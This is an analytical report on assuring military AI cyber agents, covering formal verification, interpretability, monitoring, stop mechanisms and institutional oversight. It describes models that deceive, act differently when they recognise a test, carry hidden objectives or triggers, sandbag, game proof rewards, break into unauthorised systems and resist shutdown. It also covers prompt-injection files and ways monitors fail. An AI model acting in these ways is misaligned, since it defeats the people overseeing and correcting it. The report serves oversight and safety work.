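The 123-library proofs describe a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V chip and leave out dynamic linking and faulty hardware. Far more deployed machines use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Leip's company believes is the first published end-to-end proof for a common kind of Linux program on x86.

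A Google DeepMind project used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference code (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read old messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. A reviewer can ignore the proofs, which are more than 99% of the text, but the remaining lines are still three times as long as the seL4 kernel.

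Errors can now hide in those trusted lines. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, give an example in which a researcher hands an AI tool a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool wrote the claim in Lean but made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the claim. The commander's staff should therefore write or at least review the specification themselves, even if AI does everything else.

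The other weak point is unverified code. Cryspen, a company that builds verified cryptography, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that over a decade bugs repeatedly turned up in interface code and other unverified parts, while large verified components stayed free of them. One of the libraries it discusses is libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic, complains that a bug in an unverified layer made libcrux produce wrong outputs, and that the distinction between layers made no difference to the people affected.

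### Trained components, small and large

A neural network is also a precise sequence of calculations, so engineers can in principle prove things about it. For example, a network might take one input *x* between 0 and 1, compute *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) in a single hidden neuron, and output 3*h* + 1. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, *h* lies between 0 and 1, which proves that the output lies between 1 and 4 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

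Large networks are hard to analyse exactly. Each neuron of this type is either on (above zero) or off, so an exact analysis of *n* neurons may have to consider up to 2^*n* combinations. That is about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 neurons and more than 10^154 for 512. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without examining them, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit for general software verifiers. Specialised tools can handle larger networks, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) stresses scale as an essential test of any method, because networks can have millions of parameters.

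Small networks can still do useful jobs, such as steering a drone, and a proof can cover a real requirement for them. It can show, for example, that no sensor reading within a given range will make the network command a turn sharper than the airframe can withstand. Image recognition is harder because nobody can write a formula for what counts as a truck in an image. Engineers usually prove something weaker, such as that the label stays the same if no pixel in a given photograph changes by more than 1%. That proof would not rule out a painted pattern that makes the network label a truck as a bus, because paint changes many pixels by much more than 1%.

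A large language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any verifier that treats the model as a black box needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. A practical method would have to restrict the inputs to some structured set, but the commander's agent reads whatever the enemy has left on its servers. No proof about the general behaviour of a frontier model appears to exist.

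Engineers can verify the software that runs the model. Donaldson's Keystone project, funded by a British government research agency, aims to prove that this software computes exactly the function that the model's weights define. Success would rule out errors in which, for example, one user's data leaks into another's session. But the proof would give the commander no reason to think the function itself is safe, because a model that runs perfectly can still break into a forbidden server.

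### CLARA

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded attempt to make the learned part easier to check. Machine learning works on many kinds of problem but is prone to error and hard to explain. Automated reasoning, which applies written rules, can produce a proof for every answer but works on few problems. CLARA aims to build systems that combine the two and keep the proofs.

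Grosof's military example is a rule not to target something "if too close to school bus". A learned detector would identify and locate objects in the scene, and rules would combine this information with the weapon's effects and the rules of engagement. An officer could then read, line by line, why the system did or did not recommend a strike.

The programme has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop the combined methods, and teams in the second produce a software library for joining them. No organisation can win both, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, and participants must release open-source software. A separate evaluation team sets test scenarios, which the developers try to solve in hackathons using one another's tools. The first phase lasts 15 months and the second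 lasts nine. Proposals closed in April 2026, so final results are unlikely before mid-2028.

Every conclusion must come with an automatic proof, and the system must not make more errors than the best existing one. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of learning with one kind of reasoning, and in the second it must add another kind of learning. Computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial function of the amount of knowledge put in, such as its square. This limit applies at first only to running the system, and later to training it as well.

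Calculating with a full table of joint probabilities becomes impractical as the number of statements grows. If a system reasons about 600 statements that may each be true or false, the table needs 2^600 entries, which is more than 10^180. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 2^10 entries are enough, for a total of 61,440. This works only if the groups are independent. An enemy who coordinates the movements of trucks, radio traffic and civilians can make that assumption false, so an assurance case for such a system would have to defend it.

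A proof from CLARA would also take the detector's output as given. If the detector misses two of every hundred school buses, a perfect rule protects at most 98 of them. The requirement to be "fully verifiable", in Grosof's words, therefore applies only to the reasoning, and the detector's error rate has to be estimated by trials.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can look inside large models in a different way, called interpretability. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers study what these numbers represent and how the model uses them.

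One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations from labelled examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained one to separate honest from deceptive answers by a 70-billion-parameter model. In tests, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive ones. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

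A probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies deception, such as a certain kind of prompt. Researchers therefore test a probe's reading by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that a pattern that seemed to represent Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the Texas pattern to reach its original answer. But their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

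Intervention can also help with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found internal patterns related to this recognition and suppressed them. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, so behavioural tests alone would have made it look slightly better than it was. This may be interpretability's most useful contribution to assurance so far, because more trials alone can't fix the problem.

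Audits of deliberately flawed models give a rough idea of how reliable the tools are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result does not show how much inspecting the internals contributed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI agent investigate them. Tools for inspecting internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only put questions to the model.

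A search of a model's internals that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger, for the same reason that a red team's failed attack is. If the researchers' methods would reveal only a quarter of hidden triggers, a commander's staff who began with a 50% estimate that the agent has one should lower it only to about 43%. A successful intervention shows that one mechanism affects the output, but it doesn't rule out others. The researchers also choose which prompts to examine, and the trigger may respond to one they didn't choose.

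Finding a hidden trigger should be enough to cancel the launch. For now, interpretability is worth funding as a way to discover problems, but it cannot support a high-stakes claim such as "training left no hidden trigger". Researchers would first need to show that they can find nearly all the flaws that others have planted without their knowledge.

### Whether "do not harm civilians" can be proved

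Sceptics can accept all the recent progress in formal verification and still object that it leaves out the hard part. The public wants offensive systems not to harm civilians. To prove that a system won't, engineers would need formal definitions of "civilian" and "harm", and a model of how an attack on one machine affects people who depend on other machines. Nobody has these, because lawyers disagree over some of the definitions and the consequences depend on facts the attacker can't see, such as which clinic rents space on which server.

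The objection is right about the top-level claim, and making proofs easier to produce will not change that. But a narrower proof can replace a question about a model's judgement with one that people can answer. If a verified filter limits the agent to a list of 40 addresses, the staff don't have to predict how it will behave towards any of 4.3 billion. They can instead check who owns the 40, which a few analysts can do in the hour before launch. They might still get one wrong, as with the hospital, but they have only 40 to check. The timer similarly limits how long any mistake can continue.

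Under such limits, the agent can't follow the convoy schedule if the enemy moves it to a new server. The limits also don't stop commands relayed through a permitted server. An official may read more into the word "verified" than the proof supports. Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by the term. The assurance case should therefore state the exact property and its assumptions next to the word "verified".

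Narrow limits are more useful for a network agent than for a weapon, because a filter can check a network address against a list, while civilians have no comparable identifier that a weapon could check. Most of what engineers can prove about a weapon therefore concerns place and time, for example that it will never fire outside a marked area or after a set hour. Even the limit on place assumes that the weapon's position reading is correct, and an enemy may be faking the satellite signals it navigates by.

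## Monitoring and stopping a system in use

A proof about the commander's filter holds only while its assumptions are true, and an enemy or an accident can make them false after launch. Monitoring means collecting signals from a running system so that a person or a program can decide whether to let it continue. A signal can prevent harm only if the person or program acts on it. In June 2026, OpenAI received an alert about its tests and let them continue. Two weeks later, its models broke into Hugging Face.

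The commander's staff could watch what the agent reads, what happens inside its model, what it does, what traffic it sends and what happens to the target. The table lists these roughly in the order a problem would show up in them.

| Signal | Example from the convoy mission | Who can see it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A file on the convoy server contains instructions for AI agents | Whoever runs the model | Withhold the file from the model |
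| Internal state | The model's written reasoning mentions a target outside the list | Whoever runs the model | Check its next actions more closely |
| Actions | The agent prepares a command that would delete a database | Whoever runs the agent's tools | Hold the command until someone approves it |
| Network traffic | The agent tries to contact an unlisted address | The owner of any network the traffic crosses, including the enemy | Block the connection, and halt the agent if it keeps trying |
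| Effects on the target | A clinic's website fails just after the agent enters a shared server | The victim, and perhaps the operator through other intelligence | Halt the agent and find out who needs help |

The early signals leave more time to prevent harm but are harder to interpret. A file full of instructions may be an ordinary manual. A failure of the clinic's website is much clearer evidence that something has gone wrong, but by then patients are already affected. It makes sense to answer early signals with minor, reversible steps, such as withholding a file, and to end the mission only on stronger evidence. The staff should also settle in advance who makes each decision, how quickly, and what happens if that person doesn't respond.

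### Three settings

On a commercial service, the model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can see every request and reply and can suspend an account at once. But it often can't tell who is asking or why, and it can see a whole attack without recognising it in time. Anthropic dealt with the 2025 espionage campaign in roughly ten days, banning the accounts and notifying the organisations affected. Another operation that used Claude, against several Mexican government agencies, lasted a month and ended in a mass theft of data, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*.

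The second setting is a classified network. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on its classified networks. On such a network, the developer may be unable to see any of the activity that the operator sees. The developer's engineers know how the model normally behaves and the unit's staff know which targets they may attack, but neither group knows both. The developer's usual misuse detectors would need changes because they look for hacking, which is the unit's routine work. A buyer who wants to inspect the model's activations needs either access to its weights or tools from the supplier, and should put this in the contract.

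If an agent works without contact with its operator, its monitoring software has to be deployed with it. Nobody reviews the alarms, and the agent's traffic may be visible only to the enemy's network staff. The operator might learn about the agent's effects from other intelligence, perhaps days later.

| Tool | Commercial service | Classified network | Agent without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening inputs and actions | Developer does it | Operator does it, ideally with the supplier's help | Only with software on board |
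| Human review of alarms | Yes | Yes, by cleared staff | No |
| Probes of internal activity | Developer can use them | Only with access to the weights | Only if built in beforehand |
| Integrity checks | Yes | Yes | Yes, but on a machine the operator doesn't control |
| Logs | Yes | Yes | Only if they get home |
| Limits on scope and time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote stop | Suspend the account | Switch off the server | Unreliable |

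Losing human review may be the most serious of these losses, because most alarms from even a good detector are false.

### How many alarms a good detector produces

Suppose a detector watches a million actions, ten of which are harmful. It is 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will produce:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alarms
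- 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the detector is decent. Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber the real alarms. The 1% figure is realistic, since researchers chose that false-alarm rate for the deception probe described earlier.

At five minutes each, about 10,010 alarms take 834 hours to review. If the million actions all happen in one day, the operator needs about 104 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. There would be about a thousand false alarms for each real one, so tired reviewers could easily dismiss a real alarm.

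A second detector can help. Suppose it is equally accurate, checks only the actions that the first one flagged, and makes errors independently of the first. It would pass on about 100 false alarms and 9.8 real ones, which one reviewer could almost finish checking in a shift. But two detectors trained on similar data will probably make similar mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, about 5,000 remain, and the operator still needs more than 50 reviewers.

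Reviewers also need time to act. If an alarm about a deleted database waits six hours in a queue, the reviewer can only help with the repair. The operator can instead hold flagged actions until somebody approves them. For an agent that takes 2,000 actions, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 20 needless pauses. At five minutes each, they add 100 minutes of delay, which is tolerable over three days if a reviewer is always available.

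When the commander's agent is out of contact, no one can review an alarm, so the detector has to trigger the halt itself. If the agent takes 2,000 harmless actions and halts at the first alarm, a 1% false-alarm rate per action gives it a 0.99^2000 chance of finishing, or about two in a billion. For a 90% chance of finishing, the false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than about one in 19,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 57,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, or 29 full missions on a cyber range. The staff would need more than that because actions within one mission are not independent, but that amount of testing is manageable.

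It is hard to measure how many harmful actions a detector still catches after engineers have tuned it to raise few alarms. Harmful actions are rare in trials, so staff would have to stage some.

### Integrity checks and logs

An integrity check tests whether anyone has altered the agent. The usual method is comparing digital fingerprints, or hashes, which are short numbers that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character in the file should change its hash. The commander's staff already compare hashes to confirm that the model they launch is the model they tested. Software on board could repeat the comparison every hour for the model's weights, its code, its instructions and the address list.

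This doesn't work for the agent's memory, which is supposed to change as the agent learns about the network. The memory still needs monitoring, because an enemy could change the agent's goals by altering it, and the agent's own notes could gradually widen its task. Engineers can keep the mission's goals and limits in a separate file that the agent can't edit, and compare its current plans with that file. They can also test the agent at intervals with set questions. An unexplained drop in its performance might mean that someone has sabotaged it or that it is deliberately underperforming.

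A tamper-evident log uses the same fingerprints. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Anyone who holds a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can check the whole log. The log reveals changes but doesn't prevent them, and someone could still destroy it, so at least one copy should be kept where neither the agent nor its operators can reach it.

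For the commander, logging conflicts with the requirement that the agent leave nothing behind. If the agent can't send its log home before it deletes itself, the log is deleted too. The staff could have the agent encrypt a short log and send it with the convoy schedule. But if the mission fails and the agent sends nothing, they lose the log when they most need to know what happened.

### Limits and fall-back controllers

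Limits on scope and time don't require anyone to recognise bad behaviour as it happens. Besides the address filter and the timer, the commander's staff could cap the number of machines the agent enters, the data it copies and the commands it runs. If they expect the agent to need four machines and cap it at six, it cannot break into more than six for any reason. As with the filter, ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the cap. These limits are available in all three settings and should probably come first in any plan for an agent operating without contact.

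A system that reaches a limit still needs a safe way to stop. A program can often halt, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air without falling. Engineers use run-time assurance for this, in which a monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, trusted one before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Some US F-16 fighters use a version in which the pilot is the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, software rolls the wings level and pulls up.

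The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller still has room to act. Suppose an AI system is flying a drone at 30 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The simple controller takes half a second to respond, during which the drone travels 15 metres. It then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, stopping the drone over another 90 metres (30² / (2 × 5)). If the position reading could be wrong by 20 metres, the monitor must hand over control at least 125 metres from the edge. As long as the position error stays within 20 metres, engineers can prove that the drone will stop in time, even if they don't understand the AI system.

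A safe state is harder to define for a hacking agent. If the agent halts halfway through changing a server's settings, the server may fail. The agent's fall-back could be a short script that reverses the last change, closes connections, deletes the agent's files and stops. Engineers can test the script in advance, but only on the kinds of change they expect. Staff can make stopping safely easier by restricting the agent to reversible changes.

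### A stop switch that works only for its owner

A 2026 paper on highly autonomous cyber agents argues that the owner must be able to override the agent as a last resort, without the enemy being able to do the same. These requirements conflict because defenders could use an easy stop mechanism to end the attack, while one that is hard to use may fail when the owner needs it. The paper adds that a written instruction to obey a stop command is not enough for an agent built to resist shutdown by defenders.

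One proposed way to stop an agent is a hidden trigger known only to its owner. Digital signatures could help prevent an enemy who captures the agent from stopping other copies. The owner signs the stop message with a secret key, and the agent carries a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create one.

Even with a signature, the owner has to get the message into the enemy's network without revealing who sent it, and an agent that is out of contact may never receive it. The signature check also has to be somewhere the model can't alter.

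If an agent runs until its owner tells it to stop, an enemy can remove the owner's control by cutting the link. The owner can prevent this by using an agent that runs only while its permission keeps being renewed, so that cutting the link stops it. This lets the enemy spoil the mission, but that is usually a smaller loss than having an agent nobody can stop. When no contact is possible, the owner can give permission once, at launch, with a fixed end, as with the commander's three-day timer.

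A timer can't respond to problems that arise before it runs out, so the researchers also suggest an automatic fail-safe. A second AI system, the monitoring agent, would watch the first and shut it down on detecting tampering or strange behaviour. The monitoring agent would have greater privileges than the first system, but fewer tools and a narrower task. Ideally it would also have separate weights, no shared memory and its own software environment, so that an attacker would have to compromise two different systems.

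The researchers accept that none of this provides a robust guarantee. The idea resembles existing schemes in which a trusted model checks a stronger, untrusted one and passes doubtful cases to a person, but no person is available when the agent is out of contact. The researchers would have the automatic shutdown end the mission when in doubt, because losing control of the agent would probably be much worse than losing one operation. That is sensible, although the false-alarm calculation shows how quickly a cautious detector can make an agent useless. A commander whose missions keep ending early will be tempted to make the detector less cautious, so somebody outside the unit should have to approve any change.

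Research on these mechanisms is immature, and the researchers call for substantial work to establish whether they are reliable in practice. For now, the commander has better evidence that a tested timer will work than that a monitoring agent will.

### Monitoring the institutions

All these tools inform only their operators. Congress, the Pentagon's leaders and other units learn of a problem only if somebody reports it, so reporting rules are a way to monitor the institutions that build and use these systems.

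In August 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which authorised private companies would carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under government control. It does not exclude AI agents. Just Security's article proposes eight guardrails as a minimum if the programme uses them:

1. Test each system thoroughly on realistic and highly secure cyber ranges.
2. Have senior officials certify that it is fit for use and political leaders that its use is appropriate. Tell the relevant congressional committees about every decision, including refusals, and the reasons for it.
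3. Monitor the system in real time during testing and use.
4. Build in ways for operators to intervene, constrain it or shut it down, and train them to do so.
5. Keep detailed, timely and tamper-proof logs.
6. Attack only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Increase the penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly.
8. Require stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits, including disclosure to Congress and as much public transparency as possible.

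Telling Congress about refusals is a good idea because it would reveal whether a system had failed several times before it passed. The third and fourth guardrails are hard to reconcile with an agent that works without contact. A strict reading would exclude such agents from the programme, which may be the right result while on-board monitoring is so immature. The seventh and eighth are in tension because a company that expects heavy penalties has a reason not to look hard for its own mistakes. US aviation regulators reduce this problem by waiving penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

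Private companies may also work more directly for Cyber Command under a pilot programme described in the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defence bill. Contractors would gain and maintain access to networks while cleared Defense Department staff oversaw them directly. One officer's ability to oversee an AI agent in this way depends heavily on how many alarms the agent produces.

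A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies that supply the models to report on their security. According to Vincent, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department. These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any suspected sabotage or theft. They would also have to report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions.

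The bill sets three deadlines:

- 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as theft of a model's weights
- seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when the company discovers that the issue is material
- at least every 90 days, a certificate that the information the company has submitted is still accurate and complete

These duties would give the Pentagon information it may not get now, especially about behaviour a developer sees in its own tests. But the deadlines are too long to protect a mission in progress. If a supplier discovered a theft of the model's weights on the first morning of the convoy mission, it could wait until the mission was ending and still meet the 72-hour deadline. The seven-day deadline allows a longer delay, because a company could first spend weeks deciding whether strange behaviour was material.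 The commander would want a contract that requires a warning within an hour or two during an operation.

The $100 million threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. It would probably cover the large developers, four of which received Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. A smaller firm that builds an attack agent around one of their models could fall below it, even though the firm's code determines which networks the agent can reach.

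Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Its ideas could still become law through the annual defence bill. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks has described insider-threat reporting by AI contractors as part of that bill. A weaker alternative is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas offered in June. It would have the Department issue guidance on insider threats, but explicitly would not require contractors to follow it.

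Other proposals concern what happens to incident reports once they are filed. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would create a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a Defense Department programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents. A separate bill from November 2026 would set up a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A shared record could help units learn from each other's failures. Officials would need to be careful about comparing contractors by the number of incidents they report, because a company with better monitoring will find more incidents.

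## Who checks the evidence

Reporting rules depend on a company or unit admitting that something went wrong. An assurance case has a similar weakness, because the people who collect the evidence usually want the system to go ahead. The commander's staff have spent months on the agent, and their superiors are waiting for the convoy schedule. Even honest staff could choose easy trials, explain away an odd log, or trust an address registry out of habit. The supplier also loses a sale if the agent fails. A second reader has less to lose by finding a fault than the staff or the supplier do.

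A second reader's value depends on what she can see. Suppose the staff miss 20 faults in every 100, and 10 of those leave no trace in the file they hand over. If she finds 80% of the faults visible to her, she will catch 8 by reading the file. With access to the agent, the range and the raw logs, all 20 are visible to her and she will catch 16.

### What independence takes

Access includes the freedom to run new tests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) cites a Pentagon manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, which guards against contamination.

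The reviewer also needs unusual skills. An engineer who can check an address filter may not know how to tell whether a model recognises a test. Reviewing the convoy mission also requires a security clearance, because the case depends on intelligence about the enemy's network. Few people have both the skills and the clearance, and many of those who do have probably worked for the department or its contractors.

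Someone other than the commander should pay the person who checks the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard for companies, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess.

Finally, the reviewer needs a way to act on a bad result. Publishing it works for a commercial model, because customers will read it. Nobody can publish a review of a secret mission, so the nearest equivalent is a right to report to people the commander does not control, such as a congressional committee. A power to stop the launch is stronger, but a reviewer with a veto gets the blame for accidents and little credit for successful missions, so she may refuse too often.

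No existing checker has all of this.

| Checker | Powers | Can it stop a system? | Does it reach classified military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress | It can delay full production | Yes, for programmes on its list |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI office | Writes guidance and supplies tools | No | Partly |
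| Government Accountability Office | Demands records, publishes findings and makes recommendations to the department and Congress | No | Yes, but it audits management and doesn't test agents |
| National AI institutes | Test models and publish results | No | Their published tests cover commercial and open-weight models |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | No | Not through the company schemes of autumn 2026 |
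| Commercial assurance firms | Whatever the contract allows | Only if the contract says so | Only if a military customer hires them and clears their staff |

### The test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director answers to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the office is outside the services that buy the weapons. By law, a major programme cannot move to full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. The secretary can still go ahead with the purchase after a damning report, but does so knowing that Congress has read it.

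In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support. Staffing recovered to 45 posts by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. That is about two programmes per civilian post before the cut, almost six at 30 posts and almost four at 45.

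The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the effects of the staff cut in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and a shortage of secure rooms made classified work harder. Staff told GAO that the cut made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

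GAO identified a risk but did not report any case of a faulty weapon getting through. The office also set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of its other units, so oversight of cyber weapons may have suffered less than the totals suggest. A bigger worry about AI agents is that many programmes were never on the oversight list, which in February 2026 included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some of the office's staff feared that the services would use this route to avoid tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones. Without such a requirement, an army could avoid oversight of an attack agent by buying it through the fast-track route or in secret.

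Outsiders can also see less of the office's work now. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that the department had taken all of its unclassified annual reports off its website by the end of July 2026. They argue that the law was always meant to provide for a public version. The watchdog group POGO has archived the reports.

### The responsible-AI office

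The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's adoption of AI and oversees whether the department uses it responsibly. These jobs can conflict, since the quickest way to meet an adoption target is to scrutinize systems less. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the department moved the office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025. Before that, the office reported to the deputy secretary. The office writes the guidance on responsible AI, but the services and agencies carry it out.

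*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from the audit that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of the same audit, adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

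GAO also asked ten parts of the department, including Cyber Command, about one AI use each. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the commander's staff would need them. Ten cases cannot represent the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February, but that many uses would be hard for an office of ten people to track, and harder for an office of three.

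### The case for moving faster

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which Courtney quotes, describes military AI as a race and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and it calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Courtney notes that approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

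This is a serious argument. Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so an army that takes six months to approve a model could be using an older one than its enemy has just downloaded. Delay also endangers troops who are waiting for a tool that would protect them. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He also projected that the cut to the test office would save $300 million a year. The office itself supports faster fielding. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office will combine tests that contractors, developers and operational testers used to run separately, and that it has kept its independence.

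In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon was right to remove many of its barriers, but argue that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. For example, it raised the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluators. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign an office or funding to it. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so hasty evaluation may slow adoption. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

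The case for speed supports faster testing, which usually takes more testers and better test ranges. It doesn't justify cutting the number of testers while shortening their deadlines, because that produces less evidence in the time available. The case is also much stronger for some systems than others. A clerk can correct a mistake made by a model that drafts supply requests, but the commander's agent could shut down a hospital before anyone notices.

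The 2026 defence law may help. It required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write department-wide standards for assessing AI models. Courtney says common standards would save time because each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so a model certified by one service must start certification again with another.

### Auditors and national institutes

GAO can demand records and publish what it finds, but it cannot make anyone act. Its October audit recommended that the Pentagon give the coordinating council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations. But GAO still lists as open an earlier recommendation that the department finish identifying who belongs to its AI workforce.

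Audits are also slow compared with AI development. The October audit took about two years, and its staffing figure was eight months old when it was published. GAO is shrinking too. It says its 2027 budget request would support 3,210 staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. MOAA's *Pentagon Failed to Assess Impact of Cuts to Civilian Workforce, Watchdog Finds* reports that the White House budget director, Russ Vought, has said the agency "shouldn't exist".

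The national AI institutes have the technical skill that GAO mostly lacks. Britain's institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets, a finding unflattering to OpenAI. The British and American institutes need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, but they can test open-weight models without permission. Their evidence may therefore be most independent for the models an enemy is most likely to download.

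### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who works inside the company can also examine its monitoring and how its staff respond to alarms.

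Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received access and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture.

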